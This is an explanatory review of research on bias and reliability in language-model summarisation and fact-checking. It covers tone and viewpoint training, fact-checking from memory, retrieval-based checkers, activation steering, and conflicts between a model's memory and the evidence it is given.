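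Training with FairPO did not lower the quality of summaries in the researchers' tests. Prometheus 2, a language model trained to judge text, compared summaries from before and after training for fluency, relevance and factuality. The summaries written after training won slightly more often than they lost on all three measures for all three models. Summaries from models that were only prompted to be fair did much worse. For Gemma-2-9B, they lost more often than they won, by 43 to 51 percentage points. These results rely on one fairly small judge model, and FairPO needs training documents that already have viewpoint labels.

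### Training for tone

Only a few studies use fine-tuning to correct tone directly. Lei, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Polarity Calibration for Opinion Summarization*, found that summarisers tend to amplify the majority opinion, so that mostly positive reviews produce an almost wholly positive summary. They trained Flan-T5-large, an older and small model, with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes summaries and a program rewards the better ones. The reward has three parts:

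$$R = \alpha R_P + \beta R_C + \gamma R_L, \qquad R_P = -\,|\text{polarity(summary)} - \text{polarity(source)}|$$

R_P penalises any difference in tone between the summary and its source text, R_C rewards similar content and R_L rewards fluent language. For reviews, a trained classifier estimates the probability that each sentence is positive, and polarity is the average of these probabilities. If the reviews average 0.70 and the summary 0.95, R_P is −0.25. This scale captures small changes that the labels positive, neutral and negative would not.

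The typical polarity gap between summary and source (root mean square) fell from 0.215 to 0.182 for product reviews, close to the 0.179 of human-written summaries. For political news, where polarity means a liberal or conservative stance, it fell from 0.216 to 0.183. The summaries' word overlap with human-written ones hardly changed. The classifier that gave the rewards apparently also measured the results, which would favour the method.

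Li and colleagues later applied this training to Llama3.1 and got almost no gain in fairness (EC fell from 5.14 to 5.07). They measured coverage of viewpoints rather than tone, so it remains unknown whether Lei and colleagues' method corrects tone in a more recent model.

Ordinary preference training may itself cause some framing changes. In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on Reddit posts and news, comparing SFT with DPO and with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a reward model on human preferences and then trains the summariser to earn high rewards. Both DPO and RLHF made the summaries more neutral. The variance of their sentiment scores fell from 0.210 after SFT to 0.141–0.168 after DPO and 0.073–0.184 after RLHF. Human raters also found the RLHF summaries more neutral.

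This fits the most common change in Alessa and colleagues' baseline reviews, from positive to neutral, since chat models normally go through some form of preference training. The more faithful summaries that DPO produced in the clinical study and *TrueBrief* may also be flatter in tone, which neither study measured.

Krasitskii and colleagues' explanation is less convincing than the effect. They attribute 82% of the suppression of emotional words to RLHF's penalty for moving away from the SFT model. *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization*, an earlier 2026 paper by Krasitskii and colleagues, puts the share at 62%. But a stronger penalty should keep the summaries' variance closer to the SFT model's 0.210, and in their results variance fell from 0.184 at the weakest setting to 0.073 at the strongest. The paper doesn't explain this.

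Their remedy relaxes the penalty for emotional words. They report that this reduces the drift by 18% to 22% and barely lowers word overlap with reference summaries. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the result justifies measuring tone after preference training, but not relying on the remedy.

The lower framing rates of XSum-trained models in Pastorino and Moosavi's benchmark suggest that SFT may also affect framing. But these models were not trained to reduce framing, and the plain style of the BBC summaries in their training data could explain the difference.

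### Training against primacy bias

Researchers have hardly studied fine-tuning against primacy bias in summaries since language models became the main tool for summarisation. Earlier work focused on news summarisers that select whole sentences from an article, as *Revisiting Zero-Shot Abstractive Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) notes. *Countering the Effects of Lead Bias in News Summarization via Multi-Stage Training* (2019) added a second term to the training loss to balance a sentence's position against its content. *Demoting the Lead Bias in News Summarization via Alternating Adversarial Learning* (2021) trained a second network to predict each sentence's position in the article, and used it to make the summariser rely less on position.

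*Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (2025) describes a more recent method, which fine-tunes the language model Mistral-7B to find answers wherever they appear among many documents. After training on sets of 50 documents, the model answered 77% of questions correctly when given 20 documents and 70% when given 80. Finding one answer is a different task from giving each part of a text the right amount of space in a summary, so the benefit might not carry over to summarisation.

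Some indirect evidence suggests that training can reduce position bias. *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models* (2023) found a stronger position bias in the base versions of Llama-2 than in the chat versions, which had further training. A direct test could adapt FairPO's approach by having a model summarise the same reviews in several orders and training it to prefer the summary that covers them most evenly.

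## Fact-checking from the model's memory

When someone asks a model whether a news event happened without supplying documents, the model can use only the knowledge stored in its weights. Alessa and colleagues tested this kind of fact-checking on the two Llama models and Phi-3-mini, with a plain prompt and with three prompts designed to reduce hallucination.

### True news and negated news

The test uses pairs of statements. One describes a real news event, such as "The Senate passed the budget", and the other negates it, as in "The Senate did not pass the budget". A language model wrote the negated versions, and the researchers say they checked them by hand.

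For events before the knowledge cutoff, Alessa and colleagues drew 2,700 articles at random from a collection covering 27 American publications between 2016 and 2020. For later events they built NewsLensSync, a continually updated dataset. At the time of the experiment it held 2,801 political news items from nine outlets, including the BBC, Reuters and *The New York Times*. They told a reviewer that they collected these items after April 2025. The latest cutoff they list for the three models is October 2024.

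The two sets differ in topic and outlet as well as date, so a gap between them is not due only to the cutoff. The reviewer also noted that some later events are predictable, such as a president serving out a known term. The researchers accepted this as a limitation.

### Strict accuracy

Strict accuracy counts a pair as correct only when the model judges both the real event and the negated event correctly. A model that always answers "True" or always answers "False" therefore scores zero, even though it gets one answer in each pair right.

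A model that guessed at random on each statement independently would get both statements in a pair right 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5). A model that knew nothing about the event but guessed coherently, always calling one statement true and its negation false, would get both right half the time.

### The three prompts

The other three prompts change the baseline's plain request for "True" or "False":

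- Prompt Calibration sets strict rules. The model may answer "True" only if it is completely certain and knows specific details of the event. Any doubt, or a lack of reliable information, requires "False".
- Knowledge Boundary Awareness states the model's cutoff date and asks for a good prediction if the event falls after it.
- Epistemic Tagging asks for a verdict followed by a label of high or low confidence.

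A model that had no knowledge of 2025 and followed the strict rules perfectly would answer "False" to every item in NewsLensSync. Its strict accuracy would be zero, and all its answers about real events would count as hallucinations. The preprint classes this prompt as chain-of-thought, but the model may write only one word, so it cannot write out any reasoning.

Knowledge Boundary Awareness is also poorly suited to its purpose. Alessa and colleagues describe it as a way to stop models from fabricating information about later events, yet the prompt instructs the model to give a verdict on those events.

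Two other studies tested whether models can follow an instruction to ignore what they know about events after a given date. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) found both potential and limitations. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) got better results with prompts that make the model recall relevant knowledge before it answers. This task differs from recognising events the model doesn't know about, but a model that must answer in one word can't do that kind of recall first.

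### Results

The table gives the share of correct answers for each prompt.

| Model and prompt | True items, before cutoff | Negated, before | Strict, before | True items, after cutoff | Negated, after | Strict, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, baseline | 74% | 46% | 26% | 75% | 42% | 21% |
| Llama-3-8B, strict rules | 39% | 85% | 27% | 36% | 84% | 22% |
| Llama-3-8B, cutoff date | 65% | 54% | 25% | 50% | 63% | 18% |
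| Llama-3-8B, confidence tag | 80% | 35% | 18% | 78% | 37% | 19% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, baseline | 48% | 58% | 19% | 35% | 72% | 15% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, strict rules | 48% | 56% | 17% | 46% | 63% | 15% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, cutoff date | 25% | 87% | 15% | 15% | 94% | 10% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, confidence tag | 51% | 68% | 26% | 53% | 64% | 23% |
| Phi-3-mini, baseline | 14% | 97% | 12% | 9% | 98% | 8% |
| Phi-3-mini, strict rules | 3% | 99% | 3% | 3% | 99% | 3% |
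| Phi-3-mini, cutoff date | 3% | 99% | 3% | 2% | 99% | 2% |
| Phi-3-mini, confidence tag | 45% | 76% | 31% | 53% | 70% | 29% |

Only five of the 24 strict scores exceed the 25% expected from coin flips, and the highest is 31%. (The preprint's text gives Llama-3.2-3B's baseline after the cutoff as 13%, but the 8-point gain it reports for the confidence tag fits the 15% in its table.)

With the baseline prompt, the models scored 12% to 26% on events from 2016 to 2020 and only 4 or 5 points lower on events after their knowledge cutoff, so the cutoff is not the main reason for their low scores.

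### Can the models tell true from false?

Strict accuracy depends partly on how readily a model says "False". A simple sum does more to show whether it can distinguish real events from negated ones:

$$D = \text{accuracy on true items} + \text{accuracy on negated items} - 1$$

Statisticians call this Youden's index. A model that labels 90% of statements "False" regardless of their content gets 10% of the true statements and 90% of the negated ones right, so D is 0. A perfect model has a D of 1.

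| Model and prompt | D, before cutoff | D, after cutoff | Share of "False" answers, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, baseline | 0.20 | 0.17 | 34% |
| Llama-3-8B, strict rules | 0.24 | 0.20 | 74% |
| Llama-3-8B, cutoff date | 0.19 | 0.13 | 57% |
| Llama-3-8B, confidence tag | 0.15 | 0.15 | 30% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, baseline | 0.06 | 0.07 | 69% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, strict rules | 0.04 | 0.09 | 59% |
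| Llama-3.2-3B, cutoff date | 0.12 | 0.09 | 90% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, confidence tag | 0.19 | 0.17 | 56% |
| Phi-3-mini, baseline | 0.11 | 0.07 | 95% |
| Phi-3-mini, strict rules | 0.02 | 0.02 | 98% |
| Phi-3-mini, cutoff date | 0.02 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Phi-3-mini, confidence tag | 0.21 | 0.23 | 59% |

After the cutoff, the confidence tag raises D from 0.07 to 0.23 for Phi-3-mini and from 0.07 to 0.17 for Llama-3.2-3B. Each value of D has a standard error of about 0.01, so these gains are much too large to be due to chance, but Llama-3-8B's drop from 0.17 to 0.15 could easily be.

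The other two prompts mostly change how often a model answers "False". The strict rules more than double Llama-3-8B's share of "False" answers, from 34% to 74%, but raise D only from 0.17 to 0.20. According to the preprint, stating the cutoff date improved that model's detection of false news by 15%. But it also lowered the model's accuracy on real events after the cutoff by 25 percentage points, and D fell to 0.13.

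The confidence tag made Phi-3-mini's answers more useful, but mainly because the model stopped rejecting nearly every statement. At baseline it said "True" to only 5.5% of statements after the cutoff, and at that rate D can't exceed 0.11. A measure from signal detection theory, d′, adjusts for such a low rate of "True" answers. It assumes that the evidence for true and for negated statements follows two bell curves, and it measures the distance between them. With the confidence tag, d′ goes from 0.71 to 0.60 for Phi-3-mini, from 0.20 to 0.43 for Llama-3.2-3B and from 0.47 to 0.44 for Llama-3-8B. By this measure, only Llama-3.2-3B got better at telling true statements from negated ones.

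Alessa and colleagues suggest that the label works by forcing the model to evaluate its own fact-checking ability. This is doubtful because the model writes its verdict before the label, so the label can't change the verdict. A more likely cause is the rest of the prompt, which tells the model to distinguish information it is confident about from information that may lie outside its knowledge. A run with those instructions but no label would show whether they are the cause.

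No model has any memory of events after its training cutoff, so a positive D after the cutoff must come from predictable events, general plausibility or wording. News stories seldom report that something did not happen, so a negated item may not sound like news.

### The same answer to a claim and its negation

D also equals the share of pairs a model got entirely right minus the share it got entirely wrong. At baseline after the cutoff, Llama-3-8B got 21% of pairs entirely right and had a D of 0.17, so it got about 4% entirely wrong. In the remaining 75%, it gave the same answer to a statement and its negation.

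The same calculation for all twelve combinations of model and prompt gives between 65% and 97% of pairs after the cutoff. Most of the failures are therefore contradictions, which a model could avoid without any information about the news. Larger models can also contradict themselves. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) cites an experiment in which Llama-2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not.

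### The 60% headline

According to the abstract of the published paper, models "hallucinate on 60.33% of post-knowledge-cutoff questions". That figure is the average baseline error of the three models on true items alone:

$$\frac{25\% + 65\% + 91\%}{3} = 60.33\%$$

The preprint's abstract gives 57.33%, which doesn't match the average of any column in its own table. The 60.33% was already in the manuscript sent to the reviewers and did not change when the researchers added Qwen and Gemma. It therefore seems to cover only these three models, although the published abstract describes its averages as covering all the models tested.

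The hallucination figure covers only real news items, although UC San Diego described the hallucinations as errors about items "either real or fake". Including the fake items would give an error rate of 45%, slightly better than coin flips. Counting a pair as a failure whenever either answer was wrong would give a rate of 85%.

Phi-3-mini accounts for half of the headline figure. It answers "False" to nearly everything, so its error rate is 91% on real events but only 2% on negated events. A program that always answered "True" would have a hallucination rate of zero by this measure.

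### Hallucination or a forced answer?

These errors don't fit Kalai and colleagues' definition of hallucination well, because the baseline prompt doesn't let a model express uncertainty. A person forced to answer "true" or "false" about an unfamiliar event would often be wrong too, and most people would call that guessing.

But models also deny recent events when nobody restricts their answers. Columbia Journalism Review describes a test that *Wired* ran hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen". *Wired* called such answers expected, given the models' cutoff dates. They are still misleading, because a model with no information about an event has no grounds for denying it.

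The 60% is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots mislead people about recent news, although they can do so. A better test would allow "I don't know" as an answer and count wrong verdicts separately from refusals.

### When models may decline

In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) had five models judge 61,514 claims in 30 languages that professional fact-checkers had already rated. The models could answer "true", "false" or "no verdict". GPT-4o's reported accuracy was 73%, but it gave no verdict on 43% of claims, so the accuracy figures appear to cover only the claims on which a model gave a verdict. If so, the results for all claims work out as follows.

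| Model | No verdict | Accuracy when it gave a verdict | Correct, share of all claims | Wrong, share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 73% | 42% | 15% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17% | 69% | 58% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 64% | 57% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 55% | 41% | 34% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 37% | 53% | 34% | 30% |

GPT-4o gave fewer correct verdicts than Llama 3.1 8B but less than half as many wrong ones. A newsroom that checks every undecided claim by hand would prefer GPT-4o. Mixtral declined to give a verdict almost as often as GPT-4o but was wrong on nearly a third of all claims, so a high refusal rate alone does not show that a model is reliable.

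Accuracy was often higher for claims made after the cutoff, rising from 73% to 80% for GPT-4o and from 66% to 80% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Saju and colleagues suggest that models may rely on features such as tone and formality instead of knowledge. Later training of the closed models could also contribute, and some recent claims are about older events. The pairs in NewsLensSync reduce part of this problem because both versions share a topic and most of their wording.

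Current models know far more about settled matters. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 95 claims about subjects such as science, history and common misconceptions. Without tools or the option to decline, the model judged 92 correctly.

Yang also measured a system that could search for evidence and answer "uncertain". It answered "uncertain" on six claims and got 87 of the other 89 right, a "selective accuracy" of 97.8%. A version with web search that had to answer every claim also made two errors, so the "uncertain" option left six claims without a verdict and did not reduce the number of errors. Because there were so few errors to prevent, little can be concluded from this test about harder claims.

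### Is stated confidence any use?

Users could use a confidence label to decide which verdicts to distrust, but only if the model applies it selectively. With the confidence tag, Llama-3-8B labelled at least 98% of its answers "high" in every condition, so discarding its low-confidence answers would change almost nothing. On negated items after the cutoff, it labelled 99.9% of its answers "high" but was right on 37% of the items.

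Phi-3-mini labelled 86% to 98% of its answers "high". Llama-3.2-3B used the labels more evenly, but its figures for negated items are puzzling, with 25% labelled "high" before the cutoff and 83% after it. A swap of the two columns in the pre-cutoff figures would explain this. Alessa and colleagues do not report accuracy by label, so it is unknown whether the "high" answers were right more often.

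Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Truth*, tested nine models on 5,000 fact-checked claims in 47 languages. The smaller models were less accurate than the larger ones but showed high confidence, which fell as models became larger. People who use small free models may therefore get the least warning of errors.

Larger models' stated confidence can also fail to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones on difficult questions. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) tested the stated confidence of five recent models on medical questions. The paper reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. On the specialist questions, Qwen3.7-Plus scored 0.61 and the other four between 0.41 and 0.54. On one set of standard questions, three of the five scored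 above 0.8. Stated confidence was least informative on the specialist questions, where the models made the most errors. Each set had only 200 questions, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 0.41 is weak evidence that its confidence tends to be higher when it is wrong.

Other results are more favourable. In *Rethinking LLM Verification* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 could answer "UNKNOWN" to medical questions, and it was more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil and Serpedin (2026) tested six models on scientific claims, with and without evidence. Declining to answer the least confident cases substantially reduced the error rate among the rest, while the choice of model made only a modest difference to accuracy.

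A model may also have a usable confidence signal but set its threshold for answering too low. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B's confidence predicted when it would decline, but it still answered unless that confidence was below about 39%. It declined more often when the prompt set a higher threshold.

*I-CALM* (2026) studies how to give models an incentive to decline. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and declining scores 0. Answering is then worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds 75%. Llama-3-8B was right on 58.5% of statements after the cutoff with the baseline prompt, so it would lose about 0.66 points per answer on average and should usually decline.

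Allowing a model to decline may not be enough to make it do so. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites findings that strong models often fail to decline unanswerable questions. It also cites evidence that large models tend to answer incorrectly when the text they receive is insufficient, although they still often answer correctly from memory.

### Asking both ways

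A program can test a verdict without relying on the model's stated confidence. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) has a model explain a claim twice, once assuming it is true and once assuming it is false. A second model measures how the two explanations relate, and the method combines that measurement with the certainty of the first model's output. For the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that has memorised the answer should name Canberra both times.

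A simpler check could ask the model about a claim and its negation, and accept the verdict only if the two answers differ. The pairs in Alessa and colleagues' test allow a rough estimate of its accuracy. At baseline, on claims from after the cutoff, Llama-3-8B gave different answers for about 25% of pairs and got both answers right for 21% of all pairs. The accepted verdicts would be right about 84% of the time (79% to 89%, allowing for rounding), compared with 58.5% for all its answers. For Llama-3.2-3B, the check would accept verdicts for 23% of pairs, and only about 65% of those verdicts would be right.

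This check needs two calls to the model and no access to its probabilities. It would probably work less well on real misinformation, which is rarely a true news item with "not" inserted. A false story about a politician's resignation can sound as plausible as a true one, so a model could consistently accept the story and reject its negation.

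## Fact-checking with retrieved evidence

Most automated fact-checkers search for documents about a claim and have a model judge the claim against them. The documents can supply facts the model never learned, but both the search and the judgement can introduce bias.

### From claim to verdict

HerO, a system built from openly available models, came second in a 2024 fact-checking competition. It works in four steps:

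1. A language model writes several imaginary fact-checking articles about the claim. They serve as search queries, because they share more vocabulary with real articles than the bare claim does.
2. A search program finds texts with similar words, then ranks them by similarity of meaning.
3. A model writes a question that each retrieved passage answers.
4. A model reads the questions and answers and chooses "Supported", "Refuted", "Not Enough Evidence" or "Conflicting Evidence/Cherrypicking".

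If the imaginary articles are biased towards one side, the search will favour documents with the same bias. A question can also presuppose its answer, and the last step can favour one verdict regardless of what the documents contain.

The last step is often biased towards "false". *Task-Oriented Automatic Fact-Checking with Frame-Semantics* (2025) reports this bias in a checker tested against PolitiFact's ratings. This is probably because a single contradiction refutes a claim, while support requires evidence for every part of it. A model may also treat missing evidence as contradiction, for example by concluding that a person never won a prize because a biography doesn't mention it. To prevent this, the prompt used in *LLMpedia* (2026) includes a strict rule, with three worked examples, that a claim the evidence does not address is "insufficient", never "refuted".

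### Searching with a slant

Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, tested how much a bias in HerO's first step affects its later steps. They used 500 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims rated by professional fact-checkers, and ran every step on Llama 3.1 8B.

The model first judged the claims from memory. It answered "Not Enough Evidence" for 235 of them, compared with 12 when it had retrieved evidence. The two sets of verdicts agreed on only 31% of claims. Evidence confirmed 81% of the "Refuted" verdicts but about 38% of the "Supported" ones (calculated from the other figures).

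In the main experiment, the model wrote eight imaginary articles per claim under each of three instructions: support the claim, refute it, or give a balanced view. The rest of the system stayed the same. The AVeriTeC score in the table counts a correct verdict only if the retrieved evidence is also good enough.

| Imaginary articles | "Supported" | "Refuted" | "Not Enough Evidence" | "Conflicting" | AVeriTeC score | Claims with a refusal |
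|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original HerO prompt | 28.4% | 66.8% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.518 | 5 |
| Supporting | 32.4% | 62.8% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.480 | 94 |
| Refuting | 28.4% | 66.0% | 2.4% | 3.2% | 0.490 | 2 |
| Balanced | 28.2% | 66.8% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 0.522 | 2 |

The retrieved documents changed much more than the verdicts. Bakke and Heggelund measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of documents found by both searches divided by the number found by either. The index was 0.42 between supporting and refuting articles and 0.56 between refuting and balanced ones. About half the documents in each combined pool therefore came from only one search, though Bakke and Heggelund describe this as about half the documents being unique to each perspective. If two searches return equally many documents, an index of 0.42 means that about 59% of each search's results also appear in the other's.

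The model sometimes refused to write in support of a claim that it would refute. For example, it replied that it could not assist when asked to support the claim that 5G causes COVID-19. Such refusals could leave controversial claims with fewer supporting documents. The effect on the search was probably limited, since the model refused to write an average of only 2.3 of the eight articles for each affected claim. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I am unable to", so the total includes some replies in which the model only said that it could not verify a claim.

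### Why the verdicts held

The shifts of 0 to 4 percentage points are changes in totals, so opposite changes in individual verdicts cancel out. If 50 verdicts moved from "Refuted" to "Supported" and 30 others moved the opposite way, the totals would shift by only 4 points. With refuting articles, no total moved by more than 0.8 points, yet the AVeriTeC score fell by 0.028, equivalent to 14 claims. The scores for evidence quality hardly changed, so individual verdicts probably changed. For the one claim that Bakke and Heggelund trace in detail, about a politician and a hospice fraud, the four versions of the system reached three different verdicts.

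The researchers suggest that the last step picks out the key evidence, or that the different documents had similar content. The test itself favoured stability too, because every search ran on the same prepared collection, which limited how one-sided the results could become. The system also answered "Refuted" for about two thirds of claims under every instruction, and a model with such a strong default will give similar totals almost regardless of the evidence it is given.

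A checker that searches the open web could find much more one-sided or false material. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, gave the same Llama model professional fact-checking articles without the sentences that revealed the verdict. It correctly refuted 80% of the false English claims. Deleting 40% of the most relevant sentences lowered this to 56%, and altering details in 70% of them lowered it to 17%. A careful person given only the altered article might be misled too, so the drop is not purely the model's fault. But it shows that false documents can mislead a checker, even though the totals in HerO were stable.

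### How the question shapes the answer

A question about whether the flavouring MSG is harmful can be slanted by asking for evidence that it is, or for evidence that it isn't. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, slanted test questions in both directions and had three small models answer them without sources. On TruthfulQA, Mistral 7B answered 64% of the original questions correctly, but only 57% and 52% of the two slanted versions. It answered 30% of the questions correctly under all three wordings.

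Some of these errors are debatable. When a user asks for evidence that MSG is harmful, a model that lists weak studies may only be following the request. A fact-checker, however, should examine both sides regardless of how the question is worded.

DeFrame makes a model reconsider its answer under the opposite wording, whereas MoLaCE changes the model's activations, the numbers that pass between the layers of the network. Kim and Torr, who developed MoLaCE, run pairs of oppositely slanted prompts through the model and average the differences between the two prompts' activations at a middle layer. This gives a direction, v, that corresponds to the slant. Adding αv to the activations pushes the model towards one slant or the other, depending on the sign of α.

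No single strength suits every question. In a test on Llama, individual values of α gave 17% to 38% correct answers, although at least one of them was right about 70% of the time. MoLaCE therefore runs seven versions of the model, with α from −3 to 3, and averages their next-word probabilities:

$$p(z \mid x) = \sum_{\alpha} w_\alpha(x)\, p_\alpha(z \mid x)$$

Here x is the prompt, z is the next word and w_α is the weight of each version. The weight depends on how closely the prompt's activations align with v. If three versions give the word "safe" probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and their weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the combined probability is 0.53.

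The description of the weights is confusing. In the main text, they favour versions that lean the same way as the prompt, which should strengthen the slant. But the experiments used a setting called "neutralize", which presumably does the opposite.

| Questions and model | Original wording, plain | Original wording, MoLaCE | All three wordings, plain | All three wordings, MoLaCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
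| TruthfulQA, Phi-3 Mini | 27.0% | 45.1% | 20.8% | 23.0% |
| TruthfulQA, Mistral 7B | 64.2% | 74.2% | 29.9% | 59.1% |
| TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 48.8% | 51.1% | 4.4% | 23.0% |
| MMLU, Phi-3 Mini | 44.2% | 61.0% | 34.0% | 54.3% |
| MMLU, Mistral 7B | 51.2% | 61.5% | 43.2% | 48.7% |
| MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B | 63.2% | 67.2% | 59.0% | 49.9% |
| BoolQ, Phi-3 Mini | 46.1% | 61.9% | 36.1% | 47.3% |
| BoolQ, Mistral 7B | 61.9% | 85.2% | 56.2% | 78.6% |
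| BoolQ, Llama 3.1 8B | 65.7% | 75.1% | 62.8% | 69.4% |

MoLaCE made the models more consistent in eight of the nine tests. The exception was Llama on MMLU, a set of exam questions, where accuracy on the original wording rose but the share of questions it answered correctly under all wordings fell by 9 points.

The gains on the original wording are surprisingly large for a method that removes slant. Mistral's rise from 62% to 85% on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions may be partly due to the different length limits and randomness settings that Kim and Torr list for the plain model and MoLaCE. They also did not test the method on retrieved evidence. MoLaCE requires access to the model's activations, and running the upper half of a 32-layer model seven times should take about four times the usual computation.

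A simpler precaution is to search for evidence on both sides of the claim. Bakke and Heggelund recommend this for controversial topics, though they did not test it.

### Judging a claim without its evidence

A model may judge a claim by its wording even when the prompt contains balanced evidence. Researchers first studied this in small models trained on FEVER, a set of more than 185,000 claims that crowd workers wrote from Wikipedia. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on the claims alone. It chose the correct label out of three 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same label.

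The workers had often made a true claim false by adding a negation. In the training data, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" were in refuted claims, so a model could often guess the label from the phrase alone. To remove such clues, the researchers added a counterpart to each pair of claim and evidence. One original pair describes Tim Roth as an English actor in both claim and evidence, and its counterpart describes him as American in both. Each claim is then paired with both pieces of evidence, one that supports it and one that refutes it, so a model that reads only claims can do no better than chance on the full set. The accuracy of BERT with access to the evidence fell from 86.2% on ordinary FEVER pairs to 58.3% on the new ones.

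Their remedy, reweighting, gives more influence to training examples that break the pattern. If "did not" appears in 83 refuted claims and 17 supported ones, counting each supported claim 4.9 times balances the phrase. The method chooses an extra weight α_i for each example so that all phrases come out as balanced as possible, then minimises

$$\sum_i (1+\alpha_i)\,L_i$$

where L_i is the model's loss on example i. This raised BERT's accuracy on the new pairs to 61.6% and lowered it on ordinary FEVER pairs to 84.6%. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) achieved larger gains, of 9.8 and 7.5 points, with two methods that use a claim-only model during training to reduce the influence of claims it can label by itself.

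Contrastive training addresses the problem by changing the training data. For *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) collected Wikipedia edits that changed a fact. One article stated that spayed animals tend to gain weight, and a later version called this a superstition. The earlier version therefore supports the claim "Spayed animals gain weight", and the later one refutes it. Since the claim is identical in both examples, a model can learn to label them correctly only by reading the evidence. A model trained on FEVER changed its verdict in 56% of such cases, and adding the new data raised this to 86%.

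### Memory against evidence

Today's general-purpose models usually check claims without training on FEVER, so they are less likely to have learned which of its phrases give away the label. But they can still draw on other information from their training when they judge a claim. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026) had five Llama and Qwen models label claims as supported or refuted without evidence. The models were right 53% to 64% of the time on two Wikipedia-based sets and 72% to 83% on climate claims, where high accuracy is easier to reach because nearly three quarters of the claims have the same label. Evidence improved accuracy by up to 20 percentage points on one of the Wikipedia sets and by at most 8 on the climate claims.

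*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* reports a test on 300 claims in which the researchers removed the relevant passages and left only passages written for other claims. Qwen 3.5 9B still gave a verdict on 43 claims, and 27 of those verdicts matched the fact-checkers' rating, perhaps from memory or because a remaining passage happened to be relevant.

In a more elaborate version of the checker, models propose quotations and another call to the model checks them. This version judged that a quotation about a prank website called React 365 refuted the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals.

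Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, tested what happens when a model's memory conflicts with the evidence it is given. Seven models first judged claims from memory. The researchers then gave each model the real evidence if it was wrong, or a version that GPT-4o had altered to be false if it was right. They also tested true news events from after the models' knowledge cutoffs, keeping only those that the models had wrongly rejected.

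| Model | Keeps a correct verdict despite false evidence | Corrects a wrong verdict with real evidence | Accepts a recent event with real evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70% | 43% | 57% |
| Mistral-7B | 62% | 27% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 52% | 26% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 32% | 89% |
| Phi-4 | 49% | 53% | 25% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 27% | 56% |
| Llama3-8B | 31% | 34% | 97% |

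All the recent news events were true, so a model that believed every text would score 100%. Llama3-8B scored very well on them, but false evidence changed 69% of its correct verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Phi-4 have the opposite weakness and still rejected about three quarters of the recent events after reading the evidence. A newsroom would need to test a model with both true and false reports before using it on breaking news. It would also need to test the search for articles, because Sun and colleagues supplied them to the models.

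Their remedy is to prompt the model for a verdict five times without the evidence and five times with it. The method keeps the verdict given without evidence only if the probabilities behind it vary clearly less between runs than those behind the verdict given with evidence. When the evidence was false in half the cases, this gave the best overall accuracy for four of six models, but only 57% to 63%.

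Training a model to follow its evidence can also have drawbacks. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) found that simple fine-tuning on made-up premises led models to learn shortcuts or damaged what they already knew. A fact-checking model must also be able to reject a bad source, and contrastive training does not teach this because it treats the supplied evidence as correct.

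### Where the evidence stands

Reordering the same documents can change the verdict. Bernardelle and colleagues placed the relevant evidence at eleven positions in an unrelated text about llamas, varying the total length from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. Accuracy was generally highest when the evidence came at the beginning or end.

On one set of Wikipedia claims, Qwen2.5-7B was right 82% of the time with the evidence alone and 62% with no evidence. When the evidence was at the start or end of a longer text, it scored between 67% and 76%, depending on the length. With the evidence in the middle, it scored between 52% and 63%, so badly placed evidence could be worse than none. Qwen3-32B was much steadier, scoring 76% to 83% with the evidence in the middle. Real search results are more distracting than an unrelated article because they contain names and figures that resemble those in the claim.

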